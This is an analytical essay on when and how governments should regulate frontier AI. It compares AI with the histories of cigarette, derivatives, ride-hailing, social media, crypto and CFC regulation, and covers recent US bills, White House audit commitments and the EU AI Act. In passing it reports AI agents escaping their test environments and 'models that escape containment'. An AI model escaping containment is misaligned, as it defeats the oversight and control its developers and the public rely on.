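Even a strong law would depend on the people enforcing it. In a June review of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a requirement to test models before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute added that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government might do the testing faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the approach in the SAFE AI Act, provided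 Congress funds it.

### The White House's voluntary system

For now, the federal government relies mostly on promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the agreement as continued self-regulation.

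The agreement had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some after meeting the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns.

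These commitments can begin months or years before a statute could, and the audits may teach officials what to require by law. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and a president can stop asking for it. Congress might also treat the subject as settled, though it has not done so yet, since all three December bills came after the agreement. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does, which suggests that the administration's reviews have more force in practice than the word "voluntary" implies.

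### Would a weak law block a strong one?

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The bill infuriated safety advocates.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out critics' objections to the draft bill. The draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, so companies might choose whichever offered the easiest audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public,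 but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft also preempted state laws on frontier AI and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today. Because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

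The last point is the most serious because weak federal laws have blocked stronger rules before. The Supreme Court treated the modest cigarette laws that Congress had passed since 1965 as evidence that Congress did not want the FDA to regulate tobacco. Anthropic's draft would have made the limit explicit.

Whether such a law is worth having still depends on what would happen without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong law would be worth 100 more than the current state laws, and a weak one 30 more. If Congress has a 50% chance of passing the strong law when it has not already passed the weak one, waiting is worth 50. Passing the weak law first is worth 30, plus 70 times the chance that Congress later replaces it with the strong one, so it is the better choice only if that chance is at least 29%. If the strong law has less than a 30% chance when Congress does not pass the weak one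 first, the weak law is better even if Congress never replaces it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about Congress. In the summer of 2025, a modest federal law might have looked like the best anyone could get. After the incidents of 2026, critics had better reason to expect something stronger, which is why Hashim finds the timing of Anthropic's draft particularly hard to defend. If the weak law cancels useful state laws without replacing them, it is also worth less than 30, and possibly less than nothing.

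Anthropic had some reason to want courts involved. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so it may have doubted that officials would fairly use a power to block models. Hashim also acknowledges that the draft improved on FRONTIER's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

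Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

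David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fixed costs favor large companies, and a wait that applied to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's place near the front. But the wait would most burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would hardly affect a startup without such a model. Sacks's charge fits the October draft better, since its court procedure would have protected frontier developers from the government.

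### The European Union's early law

The EU acted before most of the American debate began. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. When chatbots became popular, legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the bill they were already negotiating. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, partly to protect European developers, but the law passed and entered into force in August 2024.

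The EU AI Act's rules for frontier models have applied since August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order a model off the market. The three American bills, which came five years after the Commission's first proposal, would give the Commerce Department a similar power to block models.

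The EU did retreat on other parts of the law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also banned apps that create fake nude images.

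The Commission said companies could not reasonably comply because the technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their regulators. It also wanted to make European businesses more competitive. In 2025, dozens of companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Civil society groups saw the delay as a concession to industry. Both accounts are probably partly right, since the standards were late and the companies had pressed for a delay.

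Passing a law early therefore did not guarantee that the EU's rules would start on time, but it meant that companies wanting relief had to get legislators to amend the law before a fixed date. They got a postponement that left the frontier model rules in place. In the United States, by contrast, the people who want rules have to get a law passed.

### Existing powers

Some American officials have acted without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. That month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI said it had strong protections for young users and wanted to work with the states. In November California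 sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Rinehart expected this when he argued that governments could wait because they already had tools. Consumer protection law can punish misleading claims about safety, and lawsuits may force companies to disclose documents, as they did in the tobacco and social media cases. But these powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong. A court order or settlement might require a company to change how it tests its next model, but it would bind only that company.

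No federal law has yet removed these tools or barred states from regulating frontier AI, so the legal situation is very different from that of derivatives after 2000. The most direct threats so far have been the 2025 moratorium, Trump's order against state laws and the preemption clauses in the 2026 drafts. The moratorium failed, and the sponsors of the main federal bills have dropped preemption of stronger state laws, but a later Congress could restore preemption to win Republican votes.

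AI bills, like the Clarity Act on crypto, will lapse if they have not passed by January 3, 2027. In the new Congress, the Democratic majorities will still need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

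## What the cases share and where they differ

Even a federal AI law that took full effect in 2029 would be fairly quick compared with regulation of other industries. Congress took 12 years to regulate derivatives properly and 45 to regulate cigarettes. In the table below, the ride-hailing row covers New York City and the social media row covers federal privacy law. Waiting times start at the first serious attempt to regulate, except for crypto, where they start at the collapse of FTX.

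| Industry | Credible evidence of harm | Size at the time | What stopped the first attempt | Legal bar on acting later | What made action possible, and when | Late rule compared with the first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1964 at the latest | $8 billion a year | Congress replaced the FTC's rule with a milder label | Yes, from 1965 | Lawsuits, company documents and a split in the industry, after 45 years | Much stronger |
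| Derivatives | 1998 | $80 trillion in notional value | Objections from other agencies, then a freeze by Congress | Yes, from 2000 | A financial crisis, after 12 years | Stronger |
| Ride-hailing | 2017 | About 80,000 vehicles | Uber's campaign and weak evidence for a cap | None in New York, but most states barred cities | Better data and drivers' losses, after 3 years | Stricter, but for a much larger fleet |
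| Social media | 2018 at the latest | More than 2 billion Facebook users | The FTC withdrew its request, and Congress later split over state laws | None on privacy | Nothing yet in Congress, after 26 years | No law, and the 2026 bill is weaker than the 2022 one |
| Crypto | 2022 | Under $1 trillion in market value | FTX, whose founder backed the main bill, collapsed | Only for approved stablecoins | A friendly president and Congress, after almost 3 years | Weaker for stablecoins, nothing for exchanges |
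| Frontier AI | 2025 for misuse, 2026 for loss of control | About $41 billion a year in the US | A governor's veto | None yet | New state bills, after 1 year | State laws weaker, federal bills stricter but not passed |

### Laws that outlast the lobbying

In three of the five past cases, legislators gave an industry lasting legal protection. Congress forbade stronger cigarette warnings and put most derivatives outside the CFTC's authority, and most states overruled their cities on ride-hailing. Such laws remain in force after the politics has changed. Derivatives dealers had little political support left by the end of 2008, but regulators still had to wait until July 2010 for a new statute. New York's city council faced no such law and reversed itself in three years.

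But an industry sometimes becomes politically powerful only after the law protects it. Online services were too small in 1996 to have forced Section 230 through Congress, and they became powerful under its protection. Regulation can also be delayed for a long time without a legal bar. The FTC asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000, and only disagreements within Congress have kept it from passing one.

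### Delay is more common than permanent loss

None of these governments has permanently lost the power to regulate a whole industry. The permanent losses were narrower, such as the states' suit over Instagram and the SEC's case against Coinbase. A later Texas legislature could restore even Austin's powers.

As with crypto, an expiry rate exaggerates the danger when a lost option can come back. Suppose that the option to regulate always closes before the government learns the truth, but reopens some years later. In the small example, acting now was worth 10, and each year of delay cost 2.5 if the technology was harmful. If the government finally adopts the rule after D years, waiting is worth

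0.5 × (100 − 2.5D − 40) = 30 − 1.25D.

This is more than 10 if the delay is shorter than 16 years. With these numbers, a government could accept a 12-year delay like the one for derivatives, but a 45-year delay like the one for cigarettes would eliminate the rule's benefit. The formula leaves out discounting and assumes, often wrongly, that harm builds up evenly. Derivatives did most of their damage within a few months, near the end of the delay.

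The cases do not support a single figure for how much delay weakens a rule. The late rules for cigarettes, derivatives and New York's ride-hailing cars went further than the first proposals, while the stablecoin law and the state AI laws fell short of them. The strong rules came after the industry lost an important source of support: Philip Morris broke with its rivals, the banks needed public money, and many of Uber's drivers turned against it. Crypto companies, by contrast, had just gained a friendly president, and California and New York passed their AI laws before the break-ins of 2026.

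### What reopens the option

Disasters only sometimes lead to strong laws. The 2008 crisis did, but FTX's collapse, which mainly hurt its own customers, did not, and the AI break-ins have so far produced only bills. Lawsuits and leaked documents worked against the cigarette companies, but 15 years passed between Mississippi's suit and the 2009 Act.

New York's taxi commission could act without a disaster or a leak because it already had trip records and the power to refuse licenses. This supports the view that an agency with existing authority can act when a legislature cannot, although the commission also had the city council's support. Existing authority does little to protect an agency from a hostile legislature or president. Congress took powers away from the agencies that tried to regulate cigarettes and derivatives, and a new president ended the SEC's campaign against crypto without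 changing any law.

### Why five cases cannot give a rate

Any survival probability calculated from the table depends on the time limit for adopting a rule. If the option counts as surviving when a government adopts a substantial rule within four years of credible evidence, only New York clearly qualifies, though crypto might because of the stablecoin law. The probability is then 0.2 or 0.4, at or below the 0.4 needed to justify waiting in the small example. Counting rules adopted at any later date raises it to at least 0.6.

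None of these numbers is very reliable. Even if the five industries were a random sample, one success in five would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of under 1% to about 72%. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) use simulations to illustrate the problems with very small random samples.

The sample is also far from random. These industries are well known because regulating them was slow or bitter, and few people write about industries that accepted sensible rules early. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that choosing cases by their outcome biases conclusions. She retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

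The true survival probability is therefore probably higher than these cases suggest. But the list also omits any industry so powerful that nobody seriously tried to regulate it, which creates some bias in the other direction.

The way the cases were selected distorts explanations of the delays as well as estimates of how common they are. Every industry in the table lobbied hard, but industries that were regulated quickly may have done so too, so the table cannot show that lobbying caused the delays. Each delay also has at least one other possible explanation, such as Greenspan's faith in markets, smokers' dislike of prohibition or California's defense of its own privacy law.

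### A random sample of lobbying

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by drawing their issues at random. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years.

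Money predicted the results surprisingly badly. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Rich organizations often had poor allies and rich opponents, so the two sides were usually fairly evenly matched.

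One side was much richer on only 19 of the 98 issues, but these may be the most relevant to a young industry with few organized opponents. The much richer side won on six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy, while policy changed on five of the twelve where it wanted change. This is a small sample, but it suggests money is more useful for blocking a policy than for obtaining one.

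Existing policy had a large advantage regardless of which side had more money. Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. The president also mattered more than money. In an otherwise typical dispute, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. The crypto industry's experience under two presidents fits this pattern well.

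These results weaken the part of the entrenchment argument that relies on spending totals. AI companies' lobbying budgets are a poor guide to whether they will win, particularly now that they have organized opponents. But the status quo's advantage helps any industry that has no rules yet. Policy changed on 41% of the issues within four years, almost exactly the survival probability at which waiting breaks even in the small example. The two figures measure different things, since many of the proposals may not have deserved to pass. Still, ordinary inertia might make a later rule unlikely even if the industry gained no power, so a government that has the votes for a good rule today should not assume it will have them in four years.

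Inertia obstructs early rules too. If a failed attempt does no damage, that inertia does not affect the choice between trying now and waiting, because the government can try again later. But failure can do damage, as when the CFTC lost most of its authority over swaps after merely asking questions about them.

The study also does not show that money is harmless. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying and that many issues never reach the agenda. Most of the disputes they studied concerned established programs, not the first rule for a new industry. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the two sides' total spending cancels out, but that the positions of a few top interest groups still influence which policies pass.

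### An industry that lost quickly

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, warned of the economic cost of hasty regulation. It estimated that CFC-related businesses contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

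The first federal ban on CFCs came in 1978, only four years after the theory, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA banned them in nonessential sprays. American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He thinks it helped that skin cancer is easy to imagine and spray cans are easy to give up. Nangle (1989) explains in *Stratospheric Ozone* that both agencies used general laws that already applied to CFCs. The EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act, from which Congress had exempted tobacco.

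Other uses of CFCs took much longer to control. In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze emissions from them, but according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), industry blocked the plan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then sued the EPA for failing to act. In a settlement, the agency agreed that by 1987 it would either propose rules or justify doing nothing.

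In 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production over roughly the next decade, and in 1990 governments agreed to end it. The wait for the Protocol's broader limits was 13 years, about as long as for derivatives, so CFCs are a clear example of fast regulation only for sprays.

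DuPont's change of position in 1986 made the treaty much easier to reach. CFCs had become a low-profit business. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but few customers would pay that while CFCs remained available. In Coate and Morris's terms, the firm earned little in the unregulated business and had a better business to move into, provided governments forced its customers to switch. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance between companies and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

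Public benefits were also unusually clear. President Reagan's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's estimates. Sunstein adds that the United States would have gained from the required cuts even if no other country had made them.

Historians disagree about whether the substitutes were ready before the treaty, which matters because a rule that requires no innovation is easy to accept. Sunstein writes that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. Few appeared before 1987, with no upward trend. Patents then rose by about 400% relative to a set of other industrial chemicals, or by 135% under a different statistical method. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) likewise argues that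 the threat of regulation produced the substitutes. The evidence favors this view, although chemists had known of the molecules for decades.

Dugoua argues that the Montreal Protocol, a modest but binding treaty, made innovation worthwhile and so lowered the expected cost of stricter limits later. The protocol also provided for regular reviews and allowed its members to add chemicals by a two-thirds vote, whereas modest cigarette laws ended up blocking FDA regulation.

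### Which cases frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI has about five leading companies, and the CFC industry had similarly few major producers. Having few firms helps an industry lobby together, but it also means one company's change of position can matter a great deal. Callander thinks the best outcome is a politically divided AI industry, because a divided industry is less able to overwhelm legislators and rivals may reveal what they know about the technology when they lobby. The industry is already divided, but Anthropic's support for stricter rules may be less dependable than DuPont's support for CFC limits. DuPont expected regulation to create a market for a more profitable product, and a limit on dangerous models offers Anthropic nothing so valuable.

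Public hostility to AI makes the industry look more like cigarette companies in the 1990s than like Uber in 2015. But this hostility is harder to act on than hostility to CFCs was, because shoppers could buy a deodorant without them, whereas office workers often can't choose whether their company uses AI.

International rivalry over AI resembles the CFC case more closely than the derivatives case, where the evidence that business would move abroad was weak. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, and DuPont wanted a treaty partly so that European producers would not gain from further American rules. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. No government believed that its security depended on aerosol sprays, but the United States and China both see AI as a source of military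 power, so a similar agreement on AI would be much harder to reach.

None of the earlier industries grew as fast as AI. New York's ride-hailing fleet grew roughly fourfold in three years, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold in two. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions often fail to deal with exponential growth until it is too late, and note that the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power's growth for more than a decade. A three-year delay in regulating did limited harm in New York, but the same delay for AI would span several generations of models.

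The CFC case is also the closest match for harm that may be irreversible before it is visible. CFCs can remain in the atmosphere for up to 120 years, so further damage was unavoidable by the time scientists found the ozone hole. Congress had already allowed the EPA in 1977 to regulate substances it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, without proof that the damage had happened.

Legislators working on AI face a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* observes that the regulatory window opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful large-scale capabilities had appeared. But Molina and Rowland had described a specific chemical reaction that other scientists could test, while nobody has an equally precise theory of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. Strict limits on AI could also cost far more than giving up spray cans. If someone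 releases a dangerous model that anyone can copy, a government might be unable to undo the release even with every legal power it needs.

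## Proposals for keeping the chance to regulate open

No law can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. But where a government could still limit the harm, legislators can try to protect its power to act later without adopting the full rule now. The small example gives a rough idea of what this protection is worth. The figures are original calculations with illustrative inputs.

Suppose the option to regulate has only a 0.3 chance of surviving the four-year wait. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, less than the 10 from acting now, so the government should act now. If some measure raises the survival probability to 0.8, waiting is worth 20. That is 10 more than acting now, so the government should accept any cost up to 10 for the measure, a quarter of what the rule costs.

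If the government doesn't have the votes for the rule today, it has to wait with or without the measure, which changes the comparison.

| Survival probability | Value of waiting | Worth of the measure if the rule could pass now | Worth if it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | Rises from 7.5 to 20 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | Rises from 15 to 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | Rises from 2.5 to 7.5 | 0 | 5 |

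If a government could adopt the rule today, raising the chance of regulating later from very poor to poor is worth nothing to it, because it should still adopt the rule now.

### Assigning authority in advance

Callander proposes giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. The agency could then write rules without a new vote, and the industry would need a new statute to stop it. Passing a statute usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate, so the deadlock that now protects AI companies from a first federal law would then protect the agency.

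Congress could create an agency for this purpose or, more modestly, name an existing one. Several federal agencies have some claim to regulate AI, and Callander worries that companies and activists will "venue shop" for whichever suits them. Critics of the Clarity Act accused crypto companies of something similar. Naming the agency early also lets Congress decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run it.

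New York's taxi commission is the best example in favor of this approach, because it could impose a cap by refusing applications. But high voting thresholds did not save the CFTC's authority over derivatives in 2000, when almost no one in the House had opposed an early version of the bill that removed it. Such thresholds protect an agency from a narrow majority but do little against a broad consensus that the agency is wrong. The wording of the authority also matters, because after the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling, a vague grant of authority over AI would probably weaken as the industry grew.

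Callander asks readers to imagine the finance industry if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. Congress created it only after the 2008 crisis, and its recent history is a hard test of his idea. The Trump administration tried to cut up to 90% of the bureau's staff, then about two-thirds, but courts blocked the cuts (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). A judge later froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September a third federal judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

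The statute has therefore kept the bureau in existence, but it can't make the bureau's leaders use their powers. Trump has nominated a vocal critic to run it, and in May the bureau said it would move all staff to Washington, a move Reuters thought likely to cause resignations. A later president would inherit a damaged agency, but it could resume work without a new law.

The independence Callander had in mind is also harder to arrange now. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that similar protections against dismissal at dozens of agencies are now legally doubtful, although the Court upheld those for the Federal Reserve's governors. Congress can still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present,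 or a supermajority to agree, before an agency acts. Such rules would make it harder for one party to control an AI agency, but they would also make it harder for the agency to act.

Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill reducing an agency's power, because that power now effectively belongs to the president. The threat of a veto helps protect an agency from opponents in Congress, but it doesn't help when the president sides with the industry.

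An agency can also come to serve the companies it regulates. Callander thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would reduce this risk, but that is doubtful, because an agency overseeing about five important companies would depend on them for information and probably for staff. A broader agency has other work and other constituencies. Giving outside groups the right to sue an agency that fails to act might help more. The EPA agreed to its 1987 deadline on CFCs because an environmental group had sued it.

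### Separating the sources of political power

Callander instead proposes letting the industry grow but influencing which companies do what. He thinks limiting market power in general would destroy too much innovation, and that it should be enough to keep the companies with the most money separate from those that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. The choice between regulating AI models and regulating the apps built on them matters because it affects where the industry divides.

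For example, a law might stop the largest model developers from running consumer chatbots. OpenAI would then have plenty of money but no direct way to ask hundreds of millions of users to contact their representatives. It would also have a harder time finding and fixing problems that appear only in use, and learning from use was the reason for letting the industry grow. Callander does not estimate the size of these drawbacks.

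The history of earlier industries gives this idea only limited support. Crypto companies and derivatives dealers had money but few voters behind them, yet both were very successful in influencing federal policy. Separate companies can also pool their money, as venture capitalists and OpenAI's president did in the super PAC Leading the Future. Philip Morris and DuPont did help regulators by breaking with their rivals, but those splits came from differing commercial interests, and no government had planned them.

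Separation is itself a major rule, so it also has to come early. The FTC failed to separate Instagram from Facebook after the two had operated together for years. Blocking a purchase is much easier than undoing one, but when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, regulators could not show what Instagram would become.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, the April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, is mainly about preparing the government to regulate well. It rests on four assumptions:

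- AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- Its military and security uses will make some government oversight unavoidable.
- Building competent institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to make good rules. The spending is the "radical" part of their proposal. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify a program's cost many times over.

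Much of the program concerns information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive test results to a federal office, and auditors would later check their claims. The burden could be very light, since Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden as roughly five companies each sending one email every few months. They also want to protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law. The new protection in California's SB 53 covers only staff responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks.

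The government would also need people who understand what it receives. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money (Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times its funding). They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. Finally, they would set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a government can't control a system that a rival state has stolen.

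The final proposal is to let agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, for example, would soon have been out of date. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock argue against heavy early rules because governments predict technology badly and then find their mistakes hard to undo. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock also argue that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research, and that advanced AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the risk that Europe will regulate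 without the expertise to enforce its rules.

They contrast the 1992 law with the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has aged better. But the internet is an awkward example for a strategy of keeping options open, because the hands-off approach included Section 230, which Congress has found extremely difficult to change.

Most of the program would be more useful to a government that doesn't know what to do than to one that knows but lacks the votes. Winter and Bullock write that a strong response could become "politically inevitable" once AI poses dire risks to public safety, but Congress had good evidence about cigarettes for 45 years before it passed the 2009 Act. Even a cheap way of gathering information needs a statute if it is to outlast a president. The companies accepted the basic idea of the Biden reporting rule, but the government abandoned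 the rule after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Information can still change the politics of regulation, as tobacco companies' files and New York's trip records did. After AI agents escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the institute that Winter directs, said companies' voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. Such measures would have helped in the derivatives market, where officials could not see who owed what to whom.

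### Who has to win the next vote

A law's default can protect the option to regulate even if nobody changes their mind. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference is large because passing any law is difficult. Elbridge Gerry argued in the first US Congress that a law without an end date would allow the president or a single house to block its repeal.

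| Design | Who must act | Whom delay favors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with a delayed start | Opponents must repeal or amend it before the date | Supporters of the rule |
| Sunset clause on a rule | Supporters must renew it | Opponents of the rule |
| Sunset clause on preemption | The industry must renew it | States that want to regulate |
| No preemption before a federal standard | The industry must persuade Congress to pass a federal law | States that want to regulate |

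A delayed rule costs companies little at first, so it may be easier to pass than one that applies at once. But the industry can use the delay to lobby. European companies got the duties for high-risk AI postponed days before they were due to begin, though the rules for frontier models remained in place.

Legislators could also write a rule that takes effect only after a particular event, such as a model showing dangerous capabilities in a test. Winter and Bullock favor such "if-then" rules. Much depends on who decides whether the event has happened. If an official has to certify it, a hostile administration can decline to do so, and the delay again favors the industry. The growth cap in *Technology Speed Limits* would put the burden on companies, which would need the regulator's permission to expand further.

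Supporters of sunset clauses value the review they force. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding because Congress would have to debate the subject again in public. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, about which legislators will soon know more, and Romano makes a similar argument for financial regulation. But Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

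Entrenchment is another reason to doubt the value of expiry dates. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent, so its opponents did not need to win a vote to repeal it. An expiry date can also threaten an agency. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes state laws under which regulatory boards can disappear unless legislators renew them, typically every four to twelve years. Coffee's account of financial reform suggests that an industry would often be stronger when renewal is due than when the law passed.

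A temporary rule can have a lasting effect if it changes what people do. Ginsburg and two colleagues use a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, to argue that temporary laws can overcome path dependence. Coate and Morris's model gives the same result for an industry that has not yet invested. Firms that have already built a business around the absence of a rule are more likely to wait for a temporary one to expire.

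When an industry's legal protection has an expiry date, the industry has to go back to lawmakers to renew it. As the 1965 bar on requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements was about to lapse, tobacco companies had to return to Congress, and Congress banned their television advertising. But the law that banned it also stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, with no end date, so an expiry date guarantees another negotiation but not a good result.

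Winter and Bullock recommend that Congress preempt state laws only once it has decided how to regulate the same subject. If Congress overrides state transparency laws, for example, it should pass federal transparency requirements in the same bill. They note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state laws or fill the gap it left.

This protects state authority well, but it may make a federal law harder to pass. In the privacy dispute, California's defenders helped block a national bill that would have protected people in states with no privacy law. Companies could also fairly complain if 50 states wrote conflicting rules for the same model. Winter and Bullock reply that this danger is still mostly hypothetical for frontier AI, and that Congress can override particular state laws once they prove burdensome.

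### The danger of power in reserve

Agencies with new powers may use them too soon. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and having them "hallucinate nails". Dean Ball, who has proposed a system of private AI governance, fears that early rules will also fix attention on the wrong problem. In an interview summarized by Wiblin, he gives the example of a government that prepares for rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power.

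The small example can include premature or mistaken use. Suppose that a measure raises the survival probability to 0.8, but the agency also imposes the rule in a share m of the cases where the technology is harmless. Each mistake costs 40, and half of all cases are harmless, so waiting is worth

20 − 0.5 × 40 × m = 20 − 20m.

This is more than the 10 from acting now as long as the agency makes the mistake in fewer than half of the harmless cases. The same formula applies to a delayed rule that the legislature should repeal but doesn't. A cautious agency could therefore make many errors before early regulation became the better choice. However, a government that would otherwise never regulate has to compare the result with a different baseline.

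Winter and Bullock answer the objection partly by limiting what they ask for. Reporting rules and better hiring give an agency little power to coerce anyone, and elected officials can supervise the agency. Bullock (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, adds that companies may prefer a competent regulator if public demand for rules suddenly rises, because an unprepared government is more likely to overreact. That argument looked stronger after the break-ins that summer.

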